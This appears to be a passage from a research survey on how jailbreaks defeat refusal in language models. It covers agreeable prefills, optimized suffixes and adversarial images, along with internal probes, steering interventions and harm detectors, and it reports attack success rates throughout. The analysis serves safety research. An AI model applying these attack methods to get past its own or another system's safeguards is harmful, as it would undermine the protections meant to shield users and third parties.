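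Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that this habit is why safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They prove that if the base model already gives the next token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that point is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the gradient is less than a fifth of $C$, so training changes little after the first few tokens. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, for both refusals and harmful answers. But it levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the bound no longer guarantees anything, so these models show the tendency less strongly than the theorem assumes.

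Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short harmful passage far into a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful. Safety training therefore mostly affects the beginning of an answer, but a model can also continue text inserted later.

### Three words and a harm probe

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, examines what happens inside a model under this attack. Most of its experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B and a prefill of three agreeable words. The prefill lowered the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Six different agreeable openings lowered it to between 0% and 37%, most of them to 7% or less, so the exact wording is not essential.

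Kwon trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token before the answer. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), requests that the model complied with under attack averaged 0.975, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones. These scores are consistent with the attack leaving the model's knowledge of harm intact and disconnecting it from refusal, but they don't establish that this is what happens.

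Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon points out. The model processes the request before it reaches the prefill, so the vector that the probe reads is identical with and without the attack. The two groups of requests are also not really different. Hardly any requests were still refused under attack, so the "refused" group consists of harmful requests without the prefill. The result still shows that the model strongly represented the requests as harmful before the prefill, and that the attack's success was not limited to requests where this representation was weak.

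A milder prefill gave a fairer comparison, because the model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. The harm score predicted which requests it refused with an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The reading of harm therefore still affects refusal somewhat when the prefill is less committal, but the stronger prefill overrides it.

To find out what happens after the request, Yang and colleagues took measurements along the prefill. They estimated how each internal vector would affect the probability of later words, treating words such as "sorry" and "cannot" as signs of refusal and words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" as signs of harm. Both signals weakened as the model read the prefill. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level.

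This finding does not follow from the order of the tokens, but other features of the experiment might explain it. A refusal signal defined by refusal words should fall whenever the model is about to write something else, so the fall may be a result of the agreeable text rather than the reason the model complies. Some prefills also contained up to 500 tokens of a harmful answer, which could have kept the harm signal high.

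### Attempts to restore refusal

Kwon next tried to restore refusal with the prefill still in place. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused after each change, and after a control that disturbed the model in a comparable way. Without any change, the model refused 0 to 7% of them.

| Change during the attack | Refused | Refused with the control | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
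| Replace the vector at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests | 97–100 | 97–100 | Average for harmless requests |
| Add the harm direction | 48 | 14 | Random directions of equal length |
| Add the difference between the refusing and complying states | 74 | 0 | Random direction of equal length |
| Cut early attention to the prefill | 24 | 1 | Equal amount of attention cut elsewhere |

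The first change seems to restore refusal completely, but its control worked just as well. Replacing the whole vector evidently interrupts the agreeable answer, and the model then goes back to refusing, whatever the replacement contained.

The harm direction is more specific. It restored 48% of refusals, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions. When Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. But the random directions varied widely, and the most effective restored 60%. Adding the harm direction at the prefill and the answer raised refusals of harmless requests to only 12%. Adding it to the request as well raised them to 40%, which helps explain why ordinary steering with the same direction made the model refuse so many harmless requests.

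The effect depended heavily on where the direction was added. Kwon divided the prefill and the 18 tokens after it into two halves. Adding the direction to the first half restored 42% of refusals, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. The study's title comes from this result. But the first half included the prefill, and when Kwon changed only the tokens after the prefill, at most 3% of refusals returned. The direction therefore has to act on the agreeable words themselves, and also adding it to the early tokens after them strengthens the effect.

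The wording of the prefill mattered here too. The harm direction restored 86% of refusals after a single agreeable word, but between 6 and 12% after a long opening that promised a detailed guide.

For the third change, Kwon recorded the model's average internal state during the first part of the answer, both when it refused and when it complied under attack. Adding the difference between the two to the early part of new answers restored 74% of refusals, compared with 78% when it was added throughout and 13% at a single token. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar in a second model, Phi-3-mini, where the change restored 69% of refusals, compared with 2% for a random direction.

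This is the most effective of the specific interventions, but it may be the least informative about the cause. The states came from a model midway through writing refusals and a model midway through writing harmful answers, so their difference will contain whatever distinguishes those two kinds of text, including the upcoming words. Adding this difference could make the model write a refusal without restoring any judgement about the request.

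Yang and colleagues restored refusal in newer models with directions derived from refusal words. On one set of requests, this lowered the success rate of their fixed, agreeable opening from 65–83% to at most 4% in four models. Random directions lowered it only to 35–50% in three of them. In Gemma 4, however, random directions lowered it from 83% to 0.3%, so nearly any disturbance was enough to stop the opening from working in that model. Experiments of this kind therefore need random directions as a control.

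### The same test on a model without safety training

The last row of the table leads to the most important experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Kwon prevented the model's first nine tokens from attending to the prefill. As a control, Kwon removed the same total attention from other tokens in the prompt. Cutting attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of answers with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. The control changed neither figure by more than two percentage points.

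This could be evidence that the prefill had been suppressing refusal, which came back once the prefill's influence stopped. Kwon tested that interpretation by repeating the experiment on base models, which have no trained refusal to suppress. The table gives the percentage of answers with harmful content.

| Model | Prefill intact | Early attention to it cut | Equal amount cut elsewhere | Later attention to it cut |
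|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51 | 18 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 | 68 |

The base models depended on the prefill in the same way and to a similar degree as the chat model. An agreeable opening can therefore keep a harmful answer going without acting on a safety mechanism. It works because a language model continues text in a way that fits how the text began. This experiment supports that generic-conditioning explanation more directly than any other jailbreak experiment discussed so far. On this account, safety training determines only what happens when the opening stops influencing the output. The chat model then refuses, while the base model's output deteriorates.

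The experiment tests what sustains the harmful answer, but not how the model first gets past refusal. A model computes its first new token at the last token of the prefill, so cutting the attention of later tokens cannot affect that first token. With a prefill, the model may get past refusal simply because the agreeable words occupy the place where the refusal would have been.

There is also a small part of the effect that generic conditioning does not cover. When Kwon cut attention to the prefill, the compliant continuation became less probable, and the lost probability had to go to other words. Kwon measured how much of it went to words that begin a refusal:

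$$\frac{\text{rise in the probability of refusal words}}{\text{fall in the probability of the compliant continuation}}$$

The ratio was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training had left some tendency to refuse, which the prefill outweighed. The measurement can't show whether the prefill was actively suppressing a refusal signal or the model had learned to refuse whenever nothing else is likely. Kwon looked for this tendency in the early processing that each layer does separately at every position, and did not find it there.

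In another control, the prefill agreed to write a poem. The model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual attack. Avoiding a refusal was therefore not enough to produce harm, because the opening also had to leave the task unspecified so that the harmful request could supply it.

### Larger models and the scoring of refusals

Kwon worked alone and ran the full set of interventions on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The basic attack also worked on larger models, but less completely. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters.

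The attention experiment gave a less clear result in the 7B chat model. Cutting early attention to the prefill lowered harmful content from 16% to zero, while it was 23% with the control. But refusals did not increase, and cutting later attention also lowered harmful content, to 4%. The experiment still shows that harmful content depends on the prefill at this size, but it does not show that this dependence is limited to the early part of the answer or that removing it brings back refusals.

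A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so it could miscount an evasive or garbled answer as compliance. This seems to have made little difference for the basic attack. Kwon examined 48 answers that the program had not counted as refusals, and 45 had harmful content. But when the harm direction only partly restored refusal, many of the remaining answers were harmless evasions, so the phrase count understates how often that intervention worked.

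Other groups have found that prefills also defeat refusal in larger models. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusals fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of requests after 100 tokens. When the researchers inserted the chat-template tokens that normally come before an answer, Claude's refusals returned to more than 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The harmful text was still there, so the refusals must have returned because the inserted tokens signalled the start of a new answer. These results show that the weakness is common in larger models, but they don't test bare agreement, because the prefills contained harmful material and a model might continue them for that reason.

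### Whether suffixes work the same way

Attackers normally optimize GCG suffixes to make the model begin its answer with agreement. Perhaps a suffix does only that, and the model then continues from the opening as it would from a prefill. If so, the model's ordinary conditioning on its own earlier words would explain most of what universal suffixes do after the first few words.

There is good evidence that a suffix can do more than make the model begin with agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the agreeable opening themselves and still found that many suffixes made Gemma2-2B more likely to comply than a row of exclamation marks did. Consistent with this, their attention knockout defeated most attacks even with an opening supplied. With some unsuccessful suffixes, the model also began by agreeing but then refused.

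A training experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. Afterwards, prefills taken from harmful answers succeeded 3 to 5% of the time, compared with 42 to 57% before. The success rate of GCG attacks fell less sharply, from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. If a GCG suffix worked only by producing an opening, a model that had learned to recover from bad openings should have resisted the suffixes nearly as well as the prefills. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the prefills closely resembled the new training examples.

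Adding a suffix to the opening does not always help, though. On Qwen3.5-4B, Yang and colleagues combined GCG suffixes with their fixed opening and succeeded on 59% of 100 requests. The opening alone had succeeded on 77% of the full set of 313 requests from the same benchmark. The samples differ, but these results give no sign that the suffixes helped, and they may have lowered the success rate.

The two attacks may work differently because of where they sit relative to the chat-template tokens. A suffix comes before these tokens and can lower the refusal signal that forms there, as Arditi and colleagues observed, whereas a prefill comes after them and cannot change that signal. Kwon's base-model control therefore does not automatically carry over to suffixes, but researchers could run a similar experiment by supplying the agreeable opening to a chat model and its base model, then measuring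 how much a suffix adds in each. An equal gain in both would suggest that this part of the suffix's effect is also generic, while a gain only in the chat model would favour refusal suppression.

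## How the effect is combined with a particular request

A prefill that agrees to nothing in particular works because the request supplies the task. An adversarial image or string must leave the same room for the request, and the third premise concerns how the model puts the two together. Let $h(x, r)$ be the model's internal vector, at a chosen layer and token, when it processes request $r$ with adversarial input $x$. Let $h(\varnothing, r)$ be the same vector without the input. The input's effect is the difference between them:

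$$D(r) = h(x, r) - h(\varnothing, r)$$

Binding is weak if the input adds the same shift $D(r)$ for every request, and strong if the shift depends on the request. The suffix push that Ball and colleagues measured is the component of $-D(r)$ along the refusal direction.

Under weak binding, the answers still differ between requests, because the vector $h(\varnothing, r)$ already differs from one request to the next and a constant shift preserves those differences. Suppose two numbers describe the state just before the answer. The first represents the topic of the request and the second is the refusal signal, with refusal at 2 or more as before. Request A starts at (1, 3) and request B at (5, 4), so the model refuses both.

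| Effect of the input | D for A | D for B | A ends at | B ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | (0, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, 0) | (5, 1) | Complies with both, on topic |
| Shift that depends on the request | (0, −3) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | Complies with A, refuses B |
| Request crowded out | (8, −3) | (4, −4) | (9, 0) | (9, 0) | Refuses neither, loses both topics |

In the last row, $D$ depends on the request only because the input has erased two different topics, so binding misleadingly counts as strong. A varying $D$ is evidence that the model combined the input with the request only if the final state still reflects the request.

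### Why an exactly constant shift is unlikely

Attention mixes its sources, so it seldom adds exactly the same thing twice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), building on earlier work by Petrov and colleagues, describes this for prefix-tuning, a relative of prompt tuning in which engineers place learned vectors in front of the model's input. Suppose an attention head would produce $o(r)$ from the request alone, and one added vector contributes $v$ with weight $\alpha(r)$. The head now produces a weighted average, and the effect is

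$$D(r) = \big[(1-\alpha(r))\,o(r) + \alpha(r)\,v\big] - o(r) = \alpha(r)\,\big(v - o(r)\big)$$

Even if $v$ is fixed, the weight and the $o(r)$ that $v$ displaces can both differ between requests. The shift is nearly constant when $v$ is much larger than $o(r)$ and the weight hardly varies. As the weight approaches 1, the head's output approaches $v$ whatever the user asked, as in the last row of the table. An adversarial image placed before the request is in the same position as these learned vectors.

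An approximately constant shift can still have a large effect. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* averaged the difference between refusing and complying states over 260 harmful requests, and the resulting vector restored refusal on about three quarters of new ones. But refusals are all much alike, so one vector can more easily push many requests toward refusal than toward many different harmful answers. Cao and colleagues showed that one vector can also produce harmful answers across requests, by adding the same steering vector from insecure code to every request.

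Neither result shows what an optimized image or suffix does. To find out, researchers would have to measure $D(r)$ for one input across many requests and compare its average with its variation.

### Binding between entities and attributes

Researchers who study language models already use "binding" in a narrower sense. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, asked how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. If a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model must not answer "Paris" when asked where Bob lives.

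They propose that the model attaches a tag, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. For entity $e$ and attribute $a$ in pair number $k$, the internal vectors are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms represent the entity and the attribute, and the $b$ terms are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

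Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters by swapping the tags of two pairs. Swapping only the attributes' tags reduced accuracy on the original pairings from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now matched Alice with Thailand. Swapping only the entities' tags had the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags computed from questions about coloured shapes also worked on the question about capitals, giving 71% accuracy where guessing would give 33%. A follow-up, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), adds that the order in which entities appear also affects which attribute the model retrieves.

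These tags count as weak binding under the definition based on $D(r)$, because replacing tag 0 with tag 1 changes any entity's vector by the same amount, $b_E(1) - b_E(0)$. A constant shift can therefore be part of a very specific association.

A model needs tags only when it has to keep apart two or more things of the same kind. In a prompt with one adversarial input and one request, the model has nothing to confuse, so it doesn't need tags. It would need something like a tag if a message contained two requests and harmfulness attached to only one of them.

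### Harmful text and agreement as separate aims

In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) provide behavioural evidence on whether harmfulness combines with the request. They attacked MiniGPT-4 with two aims. The harmful-text aim was the one Qi and colleagues had used, with the same 66 derogatory sentences and no request. The agreement aim was to make the model begin by agreeing to a harmful request and restating it, for 66 sample requests. In the combined version, they pursued the harmful-text aim first and then the agreement aim.

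They tried each input on 100 other harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. Only relevant, useful harmful content counted as success.

| Input | Aim | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37 |
| Text suffix | Agreement | 50 |
| Image | Harmful text | 64 |
| Image | Agreement | 83 |
| Image | Both | 89 |
| Image and text suffix | Agreement | 92 |
| Image and text suffix | Both | 96 |

The two aims failed in different ways. With the harmful-text image, the model could write something hostile that did not do what the user had asked. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user asked for malicious software and the model wrote a tirade against humanity. With the agreement image, the model could accept a request and then write something harmless. In their example, the user asked for a message encouraging self-harm and the model responded with encouragement to seek help.

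The tirade reused several of the request's words, so the model had combined its hostility with the subject of the request but not with the task. Counting successes can't reveal this partial binding.

An image can therefore induce harmfulness without a goal, but the model does not reliably apply that harmfulness to the request. Following the instruction is separate from being harmful. This fits the objective, which does not reward preserving the request. If the image had simply put the model into a mode where it answers any instruction harmfully, the model should not have produced the tirade.

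The 96% figure is weaker evidence for combining the aims than it looks, because the combined attack also added a text suffix. For the same kind of input, adding the harmful-text aim to the agreement aim raised success from 83% to 89% for an image alone, and from 92% to 96% for an image with a suffix. These differences of six and four requests out of 100 could be chance. Most of the improvement over the image made with only the harmful-text aim came from adding the agreement aim.

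#### A second set of requests

The order reversed when Wang and colleagues used the 40 instructions from the earlier image study. The harmful-text image succeeded in 82% of answers about disinformation and the agreement image in 64%. The figures were 82% and 66% for identity attacks, and 85% and 84% for violence and crime. On hostility to humanity, the agreement image did worse than no attack (6.7% against 33.3%), though these figures probably represent one and five answers out of 15.

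Some of the agreement image's advantage on the first set may therefore arise because it was optimized on sample requests from the same benchmark as the 100 test requests. Wang and colleagues also point out that most of the instructions on hostility to humanity were questions, while the sample requests were commands. If the effect works on commands but fails on questions, it still depends on the request, but on its form rather than its topic.

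The toxicity results also don't clearly separate the aims. On the sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the Perspective API found toxic language in 67% of continuations with the harmful-text image and 72% with the agreement image. Detoxify reversed the order, finding it in 62% with the harmful-text image and 56% with the agreement image. The derogatory sentences did have a distinct effect, since 18% of continuations with the harmful-text image contained an identity attack, compared with 6% with the agreement image. But the agreement image was clearly not a harmless control, because its target answers restated harmful requests and so contained harmful words too.

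#### Agreement that crowds out the request

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the text suffix with a second adversarial image and optimized the pair in the same way. Success fell from 96% to 69% on disinformation and from 47% to 7% on hostility to humanity, even though the second image took up 32 tokens and the suffix only 20. With two images, the model tended to agree twice, or to agree and then stop.

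Wang and colleagues suggest that the two images overshadowed the user's text. This would be a real case of the last row in the illustration, where refusal disappears along with the topic. They also offer a more mundane explanation: such models are rarely trained on two images at once and perform worse when given two.

All of this comes from one lightly aligned model that already complied with 37% of the requests before any attack. The study measured only outputs, and it gives one example of each type of failure without counting how often each type occurred. Some of the 36 failures with the harmful-text image may have been ordinary refusals.

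### Optimization targets that name the request

Attacks on a model with stronger safeguards show more clearly what agreement has to contain. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) attacked Chameleon-7B, a fusion model. Unlike MiniGPT-4, it converts images into tokens and was trained on images and text together from the start. Without an attack, Chameleon gave harmful answers to 2.5% of 80 requests.

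The researchers optimized a separate image for each request, using two versions of their method. When the target was only the word "Sure", the images succeeded on 18.8% of requests with one version and 13.8% with the other. They succeeded on 70.0% and 71.3% when the target was an agreement that also named the task.

Including some intent in the optimization evidently helps. The simplest explanation is that a model can say "Sure" and then refuse or change the subject, but is less able to do so once it has restated the task. However, the successful target was longer as well as more specific, and length may matter because longer prefills were harder to reverse than a single word. Testing an agreement of equal length that named no task would separate the effect of length from that of specificity.

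If the target names the request, the image may end up containing the goal. Rando and colleagues found that an image optimized for one request succeeded on 27.5% or 31.3% of 80 requests not used in the optimization, depending on the version. Much of the effect was therefore specific to the original request, but even these images succeeded at more than ten times the rate without an attack. When the researchers optimized one image on ten requests, success on the 80 new ones rose to 53.8% and 72.5% for the two versions. With the better version, a shared image was as effective as a separate image for each request.

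This suggests that strong binding in these images comes from how attackers make them. Optimizing an image on one request does not constrain $D(r)$ for other requests. With ten requests, the optimizer has to find an effect that works for all of them, and such effects exist. An effect like this also doesn't need to contain any particular request. Removing a refusal direction computed from 20 requests succeeded on 81.3%, more than any image.

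To make gradients available, Rando and colleagues bypassed the step that normally turns images into tokens, so the comparison of targets describes a slightly altered Chameleon. When they restored that step, the images made for single requests succeeded on 47.5% with one version and on none with the other.

### Why the answer is still about the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that in successful suffix attacks, the request's contribution nearly vanishes at the chat-template tokens. Yet the model still answers that particular request.

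The model can probably still read the request itself. Because a suffix comes after the request, $D(r)$ is zero at the request's own tokens, and each new token of the answer can attend to those unchanged vectors without going through the chat-template tokens. The template tokens would then determine whether the model answers, while later tokens would draw on the request for the content of the answer. An image placed before the request can change the request's vectors, which may be why the harmful-text image could interfere with the instruction.

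Alternatively, the request's small contribution at the template tokens may be enough to identify the topic. Blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the request would help distinguish these explanations. The model should lose the topic if those tokens normally get it directly from the request, but stay on topic if the template tokens carry it forward.

The closest existing experiment used no adversarial input. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave six chat models harmful requests. In some of the attention heads, they replaced information that later tokens read from the chat-template tokens with information from runs on harmless requests. The models then complied at least as often as they did under three established jailbreaks. The advantage over those jailbreaks was largest on the Llama 3 models, which resisted them best.

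This is good evidence that the template tokens carry much of the decision to refuse. It also favours refusal suppression, because the inserted material came from harmless requests and can hardly have added any harmfulness. It only suggests that the answers concerned the harmful request. A program judged whether the model complied with its input, but Leong and colleagues did not score the topic separately, and the untouched heads could also have passed on some information about the request. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also swaps internal states between harmful and harmless prompts, but it compares only the probabilities of refusing and complying words, which do not show what an answer would be about.

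### Moving the state from one request to another

A direct test would run the model on harmful request A with a successful suffix and record the whole internal vector at each chat-template token. Researchers would then substitute those vectors into a run with a different harmful request, B, and no suffix, and score the harmfulness and topic of the answer.

| Answer after the transplant | Interpretation |
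|---|---|
| Harmful and about B | The state carries no goal, and later tokens supply the request |
| Harmful and about A | The state carries A's goal |
| Refusal of B | The effect depends on the request it came from |
| Agreement with no content | The state permits an answer but does not lead the model back to the request |

Work on harmless tasks suggests that such a transplant is possible. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) moved internal states from prompts with examples of a task into prompts with a new question and no examples, and the models recovered some ability to do the task. This worked to some extent even with states taken from before the original question appeared. Those states can't contain the original question, so the model must have combined a general task with the new question. The results varied considerably between tasks and models.

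The choice of tokens to transplant matters. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) located the most active construction of refusal just after a key point in the prompt's meaning, rather than at the prompt's final token. A transplant limited to the last token could therefore fail because it missed part of the mechanism. The test also needs a control state from A with a random suffix, to rule out an effect caused by disruption alone.

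Adding the shift, instead of replacing the state, would test the definition of weak binding itself. If the input's effect is constant, then

$$h(\varnothing, B) + D(A) = h(x, B)$$

and the model should treat B as though the suffix were present. The size of any mismatch would show how far the effect depends on the request. Researchers could then run the harmless-request test on the shift alone, by adding the same $D(A)$ to a harmless request.

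## Whether a model that complies still recognizes the harm

An adversarial input can shift a model toward compliance in two ways. It can make the request look harmless, or it can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The usual refusal direction may mix the signals for harmfulness and refusal, so distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built one in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025).

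### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The researchers first observed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that follow the user's message. The models had still processed the whole request, so refusal seemed to depend on what happens at those last few tokens. The researchers therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction with that at the last token before the answer, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

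Harm and refusal normally go together, so the informative cases are a model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. The researchers collected plain requests of both kinds, without any jailbreak. They also found the centre of the refused harmful requests, $c_{RH}$, and the centre of the accepted harmless ones, $c_{AH}$. For the internal state $h$ of a mistaken case, they then compared two similarities:

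$$s(h) = \cos(h,\,c_{RH}) - \cos(h,\,c_{AH})$$

A high score puts the case with the refused harmful requests, and a low score puts it with the accepted harmless ones.

| Mistaken case | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to harmful, refused requests | Closer to harmless, answered requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Closer to harmless, answered requests | Closer to harmful, refused requests |

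The mistakes group by what the request contains at the first position and by what the model does at the second. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction, but both kinds of mistake grouped by content in all the models only at the last token of the instruction. A measurement even a token or two away may therefore capture something else.

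The researchers point out that the model might instead have misjudged the requests in the second column by the time it reached the end of the prompt. In that case, both positions would represent harm, but the later one would be wrong about these requests. Sorting existing states can't rule this out, so the researchers turned to steering.

### The reply-inversion task

The harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering can't show that they represent different things.

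The reply-inversion task avoids this problem by changing what a refusing word means. The researchers take a request, such as one about making a cake, and append a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it uses an agreeable word to call a request harmful and a word that sounds like a refusal to call it harmless. The table shows the typical answers with and without steering.

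| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Steering toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse in the ordinary setting but answer with an agreeable word in this one. A vector that only promoted words of refusal could not produce both results. Both reflect a judgement that the request is harmful, and reversing the vector reverses that judgement. This is good causal evidence that the direction represents harm.

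The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The researchers conclude that steering along it doesn't change the model's judgement of harm, because the model still answers "No" about a harmless request. But steering toward refusal also changes the answer about a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No", and it is very unlikely to have made the model judge that request safe. More likely, it promotes words that sound like refusals. If so, the model would have answered "No" about the harmless request even if steering had made it judge the request more harmful. Swapping the answer words, so that "No" meant harmful, would distinguish between these possibilities.

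### Jailbreaks and the Latent Guard detector

The researchers then scored jailbreak prompts for harm and refusal. The scores, which they call the model's "beliefs", only measure which cluster the internal state is closer to. Under jailbreaks, the refusal score was negative overall, meaning the internal state was closer to the cluster for requests the model answers. The harm score stayed high for some of the prompts. The paper limits its conclusion to "certain jailbreak methods", and that phrase alone doesn't establish that optimized suffixes are among them.

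An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change a harm reading taken at the request's last token. The same is true of a prefill. Only readings from the end of the suffix or from the template tokens can show the suffix's effect, because the suffix can change the reading at those positions.

The researchers also use the harm reading as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It flags a request if the model's state at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, on the two kinds of mistake described above and on prompts that had jailbroken the models with adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. Latent Guard performed comparably or better across the jailbreaks. Its advantage was especially large on persuasion prompts, where it caught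 75% with Qwen2 and Llama Guard caught 17.8%.

All of these persuasion prompts had succeeded, so the 75% means that the model usually still recognized the harm when it complied. The other quarter of the prompts fell on the harmless side, so for those, persuasion seems to have affected recognition too.

The harm signal also remained largely unchanged when the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions. A model can therefore stop refusing and still keep the information that would have justified a refusal, at least when it stops because its weights were changed.

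*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions can vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. It is therefore easier for one input to work across many kinds of request by changing refusal, which the categories share, than by changing the model's representation of harm, which would need a different change for each category. The researchers suggest that the same difference may explain why training a model to accept unsafe content in one area can damage its safety elsewhere. This explanation would fit models that lose their refusals, but it fits the insecure-code models less well, since they typically kept refusing explicitly harmful requests.

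### Two reasons to distrust a harm reading

An earlier paper, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), had pointed the other way. It tested 25 types of jailbreak, including optimized suffixes, on 352 harmful requests and four chat models from the Vicuna, Qwen and MPT families. To find a harm direction, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the difference between a model's mean activations on the two sets. Effective jailbreaks lowered the reading along this direction in most of the models. If that drop caused the compliance, more effective jailbreaks should have lowered the reading further, but the paper found no clear relationship of this kind.

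A more serious problem is that Ball and colleagues took the measurement at the tag that ends the instruction. This tag is a template token, and the later study found that states there separate by whether the model refuses. The apparent loss of recognition may therefore have been mostly a loss of refusal. Ball and colleagues were aware of this risk and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens, but that average still includes some of the refusal signal.

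The same study found that the attacks had a common effect on the models' activations. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. Subtracting the resulting vector usually stopped jailbreaks of other types. Subtracting the vector from optimized suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test sets for the three models where the researchers tried it, while subtracting random vectors left 57 to 66% of them working. The common effect is easier to explain as weakened refusal than as a failure to recognize harm, because many of the other jailbreaks left the request plainly readable.

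A classifier that detects harm from a model's internal vectors can also respond to the wording of a request instead of its meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were right at least 98% of the time on requests like those in their training data, but recognized only between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. A simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data.

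In another test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous part of each harmful request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. The classifiers still flagged 63 to 92% of the resulting requests. Rewording these requests brought accuracy back to between 83 and 100%, so the classifiers had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

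Wang and colleagues mainly used the final layer at the last token, so their result does not directly apply to a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses presumably sound dangerous, yet at that position they grouped with the other harmless requests. Reply inversion also provides causal evidence, which a classifier's accuracy does not. But an optimized suffix is unlike anything in the data used to find any of these directions, so a harm score measured after one could be too high or too low.

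### Recognition during the answer

Chua and colleagues used the same two directions for HARC and tracked them across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions are closest around layer 12, then separate in the late layers and are nearly at right angles by layer 27. An attack that acts on the late layers can therefore change one signal without the other, which would be harder in the middle layers.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a similar progression, with signals entangled in early layers and separate in deep ones. It also reports that changing the recognition signal altered a model's understanding of a request without triggering refusal. In the earlier study, steering along the harmfulness direction did trigger refusal. How strongly recognition drives refusal may depend on the layer or on how researchers construct the direction. The model also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B has no middle-layer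 peak like Llama's, and the cosine between its two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network.

The plot of persona, rewriting and code attacks described earlier shows layer 27 of Llama. Rewriting lowered the harm reading in that layer and pushed it below zero in nearly all the others, so the model represented the rewritten requests as less harmful than benign ones. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the requests' resemblance to educational or safety-related questions. The pattern was less clear in Qwen, where persona and rewriting prompts both kept moderate to high readings on the two scales.

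The researchers then looked for the same signals in the answer. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of harmful, benign and refused answers, and subtracted:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

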